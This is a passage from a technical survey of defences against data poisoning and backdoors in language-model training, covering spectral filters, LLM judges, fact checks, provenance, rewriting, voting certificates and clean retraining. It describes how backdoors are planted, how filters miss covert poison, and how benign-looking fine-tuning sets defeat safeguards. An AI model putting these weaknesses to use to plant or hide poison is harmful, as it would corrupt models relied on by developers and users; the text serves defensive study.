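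Mohri and colleagues used this trend to estimate how much computing a training run would need before it became worthwhile to use the whole 240-trillion-token pool without filters. They got about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, some 2,000 times the figure they cite for the largest recent training runs. They also cite a forecast that training runs will reach 10²⁹ by 2030. The estimate is very rough because it extrapolates from 10 billion tokens to 240 trillion, and they expect filtering to remain important as long as computing is scarce. Loosening the filters partway could become worthwhile with much less computing.

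Mohri and colleagues also deliberately added two kinds of junk, random strings of letters and real pages with their words shuffled. Small models got worse, but larger ones did almost as well as they did without the junk, and some did better with the shuffled pages than without them. These results are weak evidence that large models also resist poison, because the experiments mainly measured how well a model predicts ordinary text, which a backdoor need not affect.

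Models tolerate false statements less well than junk. The same researchers expect that a model trained on enough pages naming Copenhagen as the capital of France would learn the error. To see how common such pages are, they searched Common Crawl for pages relevant to exam questions and had a language model judge them. For astronomy, an average of 2.03 pages per question supported the right answer and 0.14 contradicted it. For medical genetics, the figures were 2.80 and 0.23. A handful of planted pages would reverse these counts for any one question.

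A simple formula from the paper shows when a filter helps with such a question. It treats a trained model as taking a vote among the training examples most similar to the question. Let p be the share of those votes for the right answer before filtering, a the share of wrong examples that the filter keeps, and b the share of right ones. The filter then improves the model's prediction by

−ln[ p + (1 − p) × a/b ]

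which is positive only if a is smaller than b. In other words, recall must exceed the false-positive rate, now among the examples that bear on one question. Suppose that 90% of the votes are right, and that a filter keeps 42.6% of the wrong examples and 11.2% of the right ones, borrowing the rates at which the DCLM-Baseline classifier accepted the service's text and ordinary English pages. The share of right votes would fall to 70%. For this kind of poison, a developer would do better to drop the classifier.

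The advice reverses for a backdoor that depends on the number of poisoned documents, because the classifier cuts that number from 250 to about 107 in the earlier example.

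## Can filters that compare documents or judge their meaning do better?

A quality classifier scores each page separately and mostly by its style. Some other filters compare documents with each other, looking for a group that affects a model in the same unusual way. Others have a language model read each document and judge its content.

### A shared direction inside the model

Filters that compare documents derive from robust estimators based on finding excess variance. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) applied the idea to image classifiers in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs with 5,000 in each of ten classes. They planted a backdoor by putting a small mark on some pictures from one class, such as planes, and labelling them as another, such as birds.

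Looking for excess variance in the pixels did not work, because ordinary photographs of birds differ from each other far more than a small mark could make them differ. The team therefore used the network's internal representation of each image, which is the list of numbers that a late layer computes before the network picks a class. During training, the network learns that the mark alone predicts "bird", so it amplifies the mark in these numbers. The filter, called Spectral Signatures, then works as follows:

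1. Train a network on all the data, including any poison.
2. Compute the representation of every image labelled "bird", and subtract the average for that class.
3. Find the direction in which the results vary most.
4. Score each image by its squared distance from the average along that direction.
5. Remove the images with the highest scores, taking 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned images the defender expects.
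6. Do the same for the other classes, then train a new network on what remains.

The paper's main results cover eight backdoors. When the team added 500 poisoned images to a class, the filter missed zero to seven of them, and when they added 250, it missed zero to 57. In every case, the new network misclassified marked images about as rarely as a network trained on clean data.

The method needs a wide gap between the poison and the clean data. Suppose that poison makes up a share ε of a class, that the centres of the poisoned and clean representations are a distance Δ apart, and that neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction. The poison then adds ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance along the line between the two centres. If this is small compared with σ², the direction of greatest variance may have nothing to do with the poison. Tran and colleagues proved that the filter can separate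 the two groups if

Δ² ≥ 6σ²/ε

To meet this condition, the gap must be about 11σ at 5% poison, 77σ at 0.1%, and about 2,500σ for 250 documents in a corpus of 260 million. A smaller gap may be enough in practice, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary and the researchers did not try to find the best constant. Even so, rarer poison has to stand out more, which is a problem if a backdoor needs only a few hundred documents regardless of corpus size.

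The gap can also be too small when poison is plentiful. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the filter on classes that each contained 100 poisoned images. The filter flagged 135 images per class, but in most tests none of them was poisoned, even though the researchers had specified which class to examine. They attribute this to the small difference between the representations of the poisoned and clean images.

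### Correcting for natural variation

Spectral Signatures can miss poison that is clearly separated from the clean data if the clean data varies more in some other direction. Suppose the clean representations have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, and that 2.5% of the points are poison, shifted by 6 in the second direction. The poison raises the variance in the second direction from 1 to about 1.9, but the variance in the first is 100, so the filter scores points along the first direction and misses the poison.

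*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) solves this by rescaling the data before looking for poison. It uses a robust estimator to measure how much the clean data varies in each direction, then divides by that amount, a step called whitening. In the example, the clean data now has a variance of 1 in both directions, so the 1.9 stands out. The estimator has to be robust because the poison also contributes to the ordinary variance, and dividing by that would hide part of the signal. In one test with 125 poisoned images, the filter found 51 of them after whitening with the ordinary variance and 124 after whitening with the robust estimate.

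After whitening, SPECTRE gives each point an outlier score that combines its overall distance from the centre with its distance along the directions of greatest variance. This helps because a strong backdoor can spread over several directions, while a weak one may show up in only one.

On CIFAR-10 with 125 poisoned images and no defence, a simple backdoor worked on 63% of marked test images. Filtering with Spectral Signatures raised that to 83%, because the filter removed clean images and left the poison in place. Filtering with SPECTRE reduced it to 0%.

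To use SPECTRE, however, the defender must estimate the poisoned share of the data, and the theory behind the robust estimator assumes that clean representations follow a bell curve. The theory also requires on the order of d²/ε² examples, where d is the number of dimensions and ε is the poisoned share. With 4,096 dimensions and 2.5% poison, that is about 27 billion examples, ignoring constant factors, but each class has only 5,000. Hayase and colleagues therefore keep only the directions with the most variance, and the result depends on how many they keep. With 100 directions, SPECTRE removed 87% of the poison on average but only 4% in the worst case. An automatic rule for choosing the number of directions raised these figures to 98% and 87%.

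Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) had less success with SPECTRE. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, they ran its published code on CIFAR-10 with 1.5% of the images poisoned and mislabelled. Without a defence, the network classified 19.9% of marked images correctly. SPECTRE raised this only to 20.2%, while the simpler Spectral Signatures raised it to 31.0%. On a different backdoor, whose poisoned images kept their correct labels, Spectral Signatures again did better, restoring accuracy to 85.6% compared with 51.2% for SPECTRE.

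Both methods rely on a label for each example, which web text lacks. Within a class such as "bird", the trigger may be one of the main differences among examples. In a mixed crawl, the largest differences are likely to be in language, subject and format. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) adapts the spectral signature method to models of code, but it also processes the data one label at a time. A defender could group web pages by topic instead, though a trigger might appear in pages on many topics.

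These methods also require a model that has already learned the backdoor. Training a large language model twice would be very expensive, but a small model might be enough for the first round, since Souly and colleagues' smallest model learned its gibberish backdoor from the same 250 documents as the largest. None of the studies described here tried this on a pretraining corpus.

### Language models as judges

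A language-model judge is a model that is given a document and instructions about what to look for, and classifies the document as suspicious or not. Unlike a classifier based on pairs of words, a judge can detect that an inserted "not" reverses a claim. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested judges on fine-tuning data in *Phantom Transfer*.

The basic version of their judge read 1,000 examples, listed any suspicious themes, and then removed the examples that matched them. In the informed version, the researchers told the judge how the attack worked and what the attacker wanted to promote. They also tried a word-count filter, which flags examples containing words that are much more frequent than in a reference set. The informed version of this filter used a clean copy of the same kind of data as its reference.

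The team first tested both filters on poison from earlier studies, including a standard backdoor set and two sets that change a model's behaviour more broadly. They then tested the filters on their own covert sets, which made a model favour Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. The table shows the share of examples each filter removed.

| Data | Version of the filters | Word counts | Judge |
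|---|---|---|---|
| Standard backdoor set | Basic | 100% | 100% |
| Examples that induce a Hitler persona | Informed | 100% | 100% |
| Examples about Israeli dishes | Informed | 0% | 100% |
| Covert sets | Basic | 4.1–5.1% | 0.1–1.2% |
| Covert sets | Informed | 4.3–5.4% | 1.4–5.8% |
| Clean examples | Basic | 3.6% | 7.8% |

The judge did very well on the older poison, including a set that the word-count filter missed completely. Neither filter removed more than 6% of the covert poison. The word-count filter discarded nearly as large a share of the clean data as of the covert poison, so it did little better than deleting examples at random. The basic judge removed a larger share of the clean examples than of the covert ones.

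Draganov and colleagues then fine-tuned models on the filtered data and asked them 50 versions of a question about their favourite religion, leader or other entity. They also tried Spectral Signatures, SPECTRE and a few related methods. The next table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini, an OpenAI model, named the entity the poison promoted.

| Treatment of the data | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
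|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Informed judge | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Spectral Signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| SPECTRE | 56% | 82% | 57% | 36% |
| Another model rewrites every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |

With only 50 questions, a difference of several percentage points could easily be due to chance. The two spectral filters are hard to tell apart from random removal. Rewriting the answers helped more in three of the four cases, although it did not eliminate the preference.

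The spectral experiment shows that a low-compute version of these filters fails on this data, but it was not a fair test of Spectral Signatures, the method that Tran and colleagues proposed. Unless the paper states otherwise, its covert sets were entirely poisoned, and robust statistics needs a clean majority for the poison to differ from. The researchers also took their representations from a general-purpose model for comparing sentences. That model had never trained on the poison, so it would not be expected to amplify whatever the poisoned examples had in common, which Spectral Signatures depends on.

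The preference's survival after filtering is also unsurprising, because removing 5% of a fully poisoned set leaves only poisoned examples. In a separate experiment with mixed data, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000, so success followed the percentage of poison rather than the number of poisoned examples. If that also held in pretraining, a few hundred such pages in a web corpus would have almost no effect, because clean text would dilute them.

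The judge's low recall is more worrying for web filtering, because it does not depend on the mixture of clean and poisoned data. Even though the informed judge was told the attack and the target, it missed most individual poisoned examples. Draganov and colleagues found nothing suspicious when they read samples themselves, though they did not formally test human reviewers.

Judges would have practical problems on web text even if their recall were high. At the 7.8% false-positive rate in the table, a judge would discard about 20 million clean documents from a corpus of 260 million. It would also have to process every page, which takes more compute than running a small quality classifier. A filter that uses less compute could select pages for the judge, but the judge would then miss any poison that the filter classified as normal.

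### Sets in which every example is harmless

Some harmful training sets contain no harmful examples. In *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) studied services that let customers fine-tune a company's model on their own data, which a customer might use to get around the model's safeguards. They showed that defences which examine one example at a time cannot reliably prevent this. They built training sets from individually benign examples with low perplexity, and OpenAI models fine-tuned on these sets answered harmful multiple-choice questions. The examples also evaded a stronger monitor the researchers had designed, although it caught earlier attacks.

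Any filter that scores documents separately must treat a document the same way wherever it appears. If honest customers could have submitted every example in a harmful set, the filter must either accept the whole set or reject honest customers' data too. A more capable judge has the same limitation, because the harm comes from how the examples fit together.

Davies and colleagues conclude that a defender who uses only such filters cannot succeed, but Draganov and colleagues' results suggest that a defender who knows the scheme can sometimes recognise individual poisoned examples. They rebuilt two of these attacks with harmless questions and mixed 1,035 poisoned examples with 1,035 ordinary ones. A judge with a detailed description of the scheme removed every poisoned example and kept every ordinary one. However, the ordinary examples were plain multiple-choice questions. The test would have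 been harder, and closer to Davies and colleagues' argument, if they had been innocent requests of the same form as the poisoned ones.

The attack by Davies and colleagues does not apply directly to web crawling. Their attacker is a customer who chooses the whole fine-tuning set, while someone who plants web pages controls only a small part of the corpus and does not know which other pages a developer will keep. Their point about separate scoring still applies.

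A filter could judge documents in groups instead of one at a time, but it would need a way to choose the groups. A corpus of 260 million documents contains about 34 quadrillion pairs, far too many for a judge to read, and even more groups of three or more. Duplicate removal solves a similar problem by comparing short fingerprints, but it finds only documents that share wording. Finding poisoned documents that share an effect and little else would require a different kind of fingerprint. Spectral Signatures attempts this with model representations.

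### Checking claims against a reference

False claims give a defender something more definite to check. In a January 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Alber and colleagues simulated an attack on the Pile, a widely used open training corpus, by adding false medical text written by a language model. According to NYU Langone, the hospital system where the team works, corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of harmful answers. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* puts the rise in harmful completions at 4.8%. Standard tests of medical language models did not reveal the poisoning.

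The team's defence uses a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relationships, such as which drug treats which disease. It compares medical claims with the graph and flags those that the graph does not support. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the harmful passages (recall), and 81.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful (precision). The method does not depend on style, so fluent writing does not help misinformation evade it.

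However, the defence screens a finished model's answers, not its training documents. Its precision would be much lower on a training corpus, where harmful passages are rarer. If half of the passages in the simulation were harmful, for example, the two figures would imply a false-positive rate of about 21%. If a filter with those rates screened a million training documents, ten of them poisoned, it would remove nine of the poisoned documents and about 210,000 clean ones.

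A reference also covers only what its compilers have entered, so the graph may lack a rare disease or a new and correct medical finding. Much of the poison described earlier makes no checkable claim. No database could disprove a preference for one company over its rival, and a backdoor that produces gibberish or switches language does not depend on a factual error. Fact checks are therefore most promising in fields such as medicine, where experts have written down a large body of settled knowledge.

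### Backdoors that look like ordinary features

Every filter in this section assumes something about how poison differs from clean data. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable, because without assumptions about the data nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a naturally occurring feature.

They support the argument with examples from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In one, they pasted pictures of hats onto some photographs of cats and left the labels correct. The trained model then tended to classify other images as cats when they contained a hat. A collection in which many cats happened to wear hats could have produced the same result without an attacker. In another, they left the training data unchanged and found that adding a tennis ball to an unrelated photograph made the model answer "tennis ball". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep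 Learning Models* (2022) reports many similar weaknesses in models that nobody had poisoned.

If an attacker and an honest photographer could produce the same dataset, a detector that receives only the dataset must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. The same problem arises in the subpopulation example, where half of a group has one label and half has the other.

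This rules out a detector that works for every dataset and every backdoor. It doesn't show that any particular backdoor is hard to find, and Draganov and colleagues' filters removed all of the standard backdoor set. Khaddaj and colleagues give examples rather than a theorem, so they leave open how many practical attacks resemble natural features this closely. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) has a formal result, but it concerns a malicious trainer who controls the training process and holds a secret key, which is much more power than someone has who can only add documents to a crawl.

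A defender has to choose which assumption to make. Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by their assumptions and point out how each can fail.

| Assumption | How it fails |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples have separate representations, as in Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE | An attacker who knows the defence keeps them close together |
| The trigger has a certain form, such as a small patch | The trigger is large but looks natural, like a hat |
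| Training on poison does not improve accuracy on clean data | The poisoned examples have correct labels and are useful for learning |
| Common features are enough for good accuracy, so the model can ignore anything rare | Many useful features are rare |

They propose a different assumption, which is that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. Let g(k) be how strongly a model predicts the given label for examples with some feature, after training on exactly k other examples that have it. The strength of the feature is the effect of one more example:

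s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A successful backdoor has to be strong at some point. If its success rate rises from zero to 90% over 250 poisoned examples, each example adds an average of 0.36 percentage points. Adding one more picture containing grass changes a model's predictions far less. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that if a natural feature were stronger than the backdoor, an attacker could exploit that feature without poisoning anything.

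To measure strength, they trained 100,000 small networks, each on a random half of CIFAR-10. They used the results to estimate how much each training image affects the prediction for every other image, and searched for a group of images that strongly reinforce each other. They proved that the best such group is exactly the set of poisoned images if the estimates are accurate and the backdoor is the strongest feature by a large enough margin. Finding the best group would take too long, so they used an approximate search and removed the 10% of images it selected most often.

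This worked in all eight of their experiments. The defence raised accuracy on marked images from between 11% and 76% to at least 83%, and lowered accuracy on clean images by about two or three percentage points. A simpler defence, which assumes that poison does not improve accuracy on clean data, did about as well in most of the experiments but left one of the backdoors partly working.

In one experiment with 5% poison, the method almost failed at first. Each network was trained on half the images, and half the poison was already enough to teach the backdoor fully, so one more poisoned example made no difference and the measured strength was close to zero. The researchers fixed this by training each network on 30% of the images. They also removed 20% of the images instead of 10%, because there was more poison to catch. A defender who didn't know how much poison to expect would have to try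 several sizes.

Nobody could train 100,000 large language models to find 250 documents, so web text would need a way to estimate strength that takes far less computation. The assumption itself may also be less safe for text. A model probably needs only a few examples to learn what follows many harmless phrases, such as the opening of a software licence or the name of a new product. By this measure, those phrases would look much like a trigger, and removing them would delete correct information. A slanted opinion, by contrast, could be weaker than many ordinary features of the text. In Graf and colleagues' experiments, preferences shifted gradually as the amount of poison grew, so each planted passage had only a small effect.

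## What protects a model when some poison gets through?

The filters described so far work only if poison differs from clean data in its wording, its meaning or its effect on a model. Some defences don't need this difference. A developer can judge a document by its source, rewrite it, limit how many models it can influence, or continue training the model on clean data. Researchers have tried few of these defences on pretraining.

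### Judging documents by their source

Provenance means where a document came from, who could edit it and when it appeared. An attacker can choose every word of a planted comment, but the comment is still on a page where outsiders can post, and it can't have appeared before the attack began.

Graf and colleagues propose several ways to use this, but they did not test any of them. Developers could extract reader comments separately from the main text, then drop them or filter them more strictly. They could give less weight to pages that accept comments from people without an account. They could also compare crawls of the same page over time and treat newly added user text as riskier.

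Their figures suggest that dropping every page that accepts comments without an account would remove less than 1% of the crawl. About 3.4% of crawled pages had comments, and in a larger count, 23% of the pages with comments accepted posts without an account. Comparing crawls would be less precise, because ordinary readers also post between one crawl and the next. Separating comments from articles wouldn't help with forums, wikis and code repositories, where outsiders write the main text.

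A developer could exclude those sites. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) tried this with an AI agent that searches the web and writes reports. Blocking a fixed list of user-written sites lowered the average quality score over 176 queries only from 4.30 to 4.26. However, the score mainly reflects how well the underlying model writes, so it could miss a loss of useful sources. The block also removes real community expertise, and it misses publicly editable sites that are not on the list. The loss could be larger in pretraining, where developers value some of this text highly. For example, the developers of the DCLM-Baseline classifier trained it partly on text from a Reddit forum as examples of good text.

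Trust can also be a matter of degree. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) tested this on an agent's memory, a store of notes that the agent searches when it answers a question. The researchers added 360 false notes, 1.2% of the store, and labelled them untrusted. A filter that screened the content of new notes accepted all of them. Without a defence, the memory kept 35% of its value on 120 questions. Ranking untrusted notes lower raised this to 37% at the original setting, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and to 56% after the researchers more than doubled the weight given to trust.

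The label didn't have to identify the poison exactly to help. In a second test, ranking untrusted notes lower raised accuracy from 32% to 70%, even though about 94% of them were harmless. But none of those harmless notes came from the conversations that held the answers, so the ranking didn't push any answers down. The web is different because pages that anyone can edit often contain the right answer.

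Checking provenance works best when someone has already identified a bad source. Zhang and colleagues found the 564 Common Crawl documents from crawler traps and a poisoning service by searching for three web addresses that Reddit users had disclosed. Blocking those addresses would have removed the documents no matter how well they read, but would have missed any address that nobody had disclosed.

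### Rewriting pages before training

Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training, because this can improve the data. Graf and colleagues tested whether this rewriting also removes poison. They planted four kinds of poison in pages that had passed all the quality filters, split each page into passages of up to 225 words, and had a small OpenAI model paraphrase each passage in the style of Wikipedia.

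| Type of poison | What they looked for afterwards | Documents in which it survived |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | The trigger and random characters | 1.2% |
| Repeated instructions after a trigger | The repeated text | 1.0% |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | The harmful answer | 70.0% |
| Claims that one of two rivals is better | The claim | 65.3% |

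Paraphrasing follows the same pattern as outlier removal. It moves a document towards ordinary prose, so it completely changes a string of random characters but is unlikely to change a fluent claim. The instruction to paraphrase also requires the model to preserve the meaning, which is where the poison is in the last row.

If an attacker planted 250 pages, about 17 would keep the trigger at the rate in the table, and about 163 would keep a claim. Seventeen is far fewer than the 100 documents that failed to plant a backdoor in experiments by Souly and colleagues. But the triggers in the rewriting test were artificial strings, so the result may not hold for triggers made of ordinary words. A harmful answer that has lost its trigger could still teach the model something, because it is now an ordinary example of a harmful answer.

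Rewriting has done better on fine-tuning data. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) reports that rewriting protected models against backdoors and poison without triggers. In tests by Draganov and colleagues, it weakened three of four planted preferences. These results do not necessarily contradict those of Graf and colleagues, who checked whether claims remained in the text but did not train a model on it. A claim that survives in weaker or more varied wording might affect a model less.

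Rewriting a whole corpus takes a lot of computation. By a common rule of thumb, a model needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter to read or write a token, and about six to train on one. A rewriter one-tenth the size of the final model would add about 7% to the training computation. A developer who already rewrites pages to improve their quality would get the protection with no extra computation.

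### Letting many models vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a method that limits each training example's influence to a single vote. A fixed rule assigns each example to one of k groups based only on its content, so adding an example doesn't change which groups the others are in. The developer trains a separate model on each group. All k models vote on each input, and the answer with the most votes is the output. The method assumes the worst case, in which one poisoned example gives the attacker complete control of its group's model.

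Suppose 11 models judge an email, and 8 vote "spam" and 3 vote "legitimate". One poisoned example can change at most one vote, which makes the count 7 to 4. A second can make it 6 to 5, and "spam" still wins. Only a third could reverse the result, so the answer is certain to withstand any two poisoned examples, whatever they contain. Apart from a small adjustment for ties, the number of poisoned examples an answer can withstand is

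(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2, rounded down

This number is called a certificate. It applies to one input at a time, so it avoids the weakness of guarantees about average error.

A certificate cannot exceed half the number of models, so strong protection needs many models, which leaves each with less data to learn from. The table shows the effect on three image datasets. The last column gives the number of images that could be added or removed with the vote still right on half of the test images.

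| Images | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
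| CIFAR-10 photographs | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | – |

A model can learn digits from a few dozen examples, so the combined vote of thousands of weak models is still accurate. With the photographs and traffic signs, adding models made each one so inaccurate that the certificates shrank.

Researchers disagree about whether such certificates cover backdoors. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) states that partitioning methods cannot handle backdoors, while *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states that they can, provided the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data. The answer depends largely on which input the certificate is for. A certificate for an email does not apply to the same email with a trigger added, but the vote on the altered email has its own certificate.

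Pretraining is a much harder case than image classification. To withstand 250 poisoned documents, about 500 models would all have to agree. If a developer split 260 billion tokens among 500 models, each would get 520 million. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, compared with 13 billion for a single model trained on everything. The developer could make the models larger, but each would still be trained on only 520 million tokens, and all 500 would have to run for every word they generate.

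### Voting in post-training

The method takes less compute if the models share a pretrained base and differ only in their fine-tuning. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, split 50,000 examples of an assistant choosing software tools into 500 groups of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of a one-billion-parameter model on each group. The tool with the most votes was the right one 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. In the median case, an attacker would have had to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to change which tool won the vote.

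Running all 500 models one after another on a single GPU took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. The researchers point out that running them in parallel on enough GPUs would remove the delay, but not the extra computing. Fine-tuning only the last three layers of each model made answers about six times faster, but lowered accuracy to 54% and the median certificate to 163.

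Longer answers are harder to protect because every word affects the words after it, and models that agree on the content may still phrase it differently. When 20 models voted, the researchers could guarantee only about the first six to eight tokens of an answer against a single poisoned example. The guarantee extended to about 20 to 27 tokens when they only had to rule out a single poisoned example making the models produce one particular harmful answer.

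They also tried a real attack that poisoned 10% of the preference data used to train the models. That is far more than any certificate from 20 models could cover, but voting still helped. In the worst case, the attack's success rate fell from 48.9% with one model to 5.7% with 20, possibly because each of the 20 models trained on only a twentieth as many poisoned examples as the single model, even though the share of poison was about the same.

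None of this protects against poison in pretraining. All the fine-tuned models start from the same base, so a backdoor in that base could change every vote.

### Grouping data by date

Training data can also be divided by date. In *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, one of the few real tests of provenance as a defence, Wang and Feizi (2023) trained a separate classifier on each month of headlines from a news site and combined the votes of the latest 24 to categorise a new headline. They assume that an attacker can add any number of headlines but cannot backdate them.

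An attack that began eight months ago can affect only the latest eight models. Suppose 13 of the 16 older models vote "politics" and 3 vote "world news". Even if the attacker controls all eight recent votes, "world news" gets only 11, so "politics" wins. This holds however many headlines the attacker poisons, which is a major advantage when an attacker can easily post more.

For a sizeable share of the headlines, the vote was provably safe against attacks that had begun no more than 8 to 11 months earlier. The vote requires little extra training, because a developer who updates a model every month can keep the old ones. But even the most accurate single model chose the right category, out of 41, only 54% of the time.

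Relying on older data can also reduce accuracy. When Wang and Feizi trained a single classifier on the latest twelve months of data instead of the latest month, its accuracy fell from 59% to 26% on world news, although it rose from 52% to 62% on travel. The guarantee also does not cover the pretrained language model that the classifiers shared. For web pretraining, a developer could divide pages by the date when a crawler first saved them, but nobody in these studies trained language models on separate periods of the web and had them vote.

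### Training further on clean data

A developer can also hope that later training will erase what the poison taught. When Souly and colleagues continued to pretrain Pythia on clean text, its language-switching backdoor weakened slowly. In one run, the backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the amount of clean training. If doubling that amount lowers the rate by five points, for example, lowering it by another five takes another doubling. Clean training also quickly stopped the model from reacting to phrases that resembled the trigger, which would make the remaining backdoor harder to find by trial and error.

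Fine-tuning on clean data did more. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a backdoor learned early in fine-tuning almost disappeared after 100,000 clean examples. The simulated post-training that almost removed the language-switching backdoor from Pythia targeted that behaviour directly by teaching the model to answer German questions in English. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 100 such examples reduced the backdoor's success rate below 30%, though not to zero.

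In both cases, however, the researchers knew which behaviour to train against, and a real developer usually would not. Ordinary safety training does target one likely behaviour, compliance with harmful requests. That may be why, of the four behaviours Zhang, Rando and colleagues planted in their 2024 pretraining experiments, only that one failed to survive post-training.

Other results on persistence conflict. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), cited by Souly and colleagues, planted backdoors in one of Anthropic's Claude models during fine-tuning and found that they survived standard post-training, particularly in larger models. Hu and colleagues found that poison written as ordinary prose also survived clean post-training, and more so in larger models. But in Graf and colleagues' experiments, slanted opinions weakened after instruction tuning, most of all in the larger models. Fendley and colleagues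 conclude in their review that further clean training worked well in some studies but does not protect against every attack. A developer can therefore expect clean training to weaken many backdoors, but can't assume that it has removed a particular one.

### Checking the finished model and limiting its actions

Standard tests are unlikely to show whether a backdoor remains. Souly and colleagues compared a poisoned Pythia model with the original on eight common benchmarks, and the scores never differed by more than one percentage point. In more specialised checks, defenders try to reconstruct the trigger or look for internal patterns that distinguish backdoored models from clean ones. They can also alter each input slightly to try to break any trigger in it, but this can fail if the trigger is the text's meaning rather than its exact wording.

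A developer can also limit the harm from a backdoor that nobody finds. An agent that needs a person's approval to send money or run a downloaded program cannot do either on its own, even if its training data was poisoned. Ghitu and Wicker suggest using certificates to direct that person's attention. If an assistant proposed a bank transfer, the software could highlight any detail that a few poisoned examples might have changed, so the user would know to check it. Such limits do not help against slanted opinions, because a model needs no special permissions to mislead a reader.
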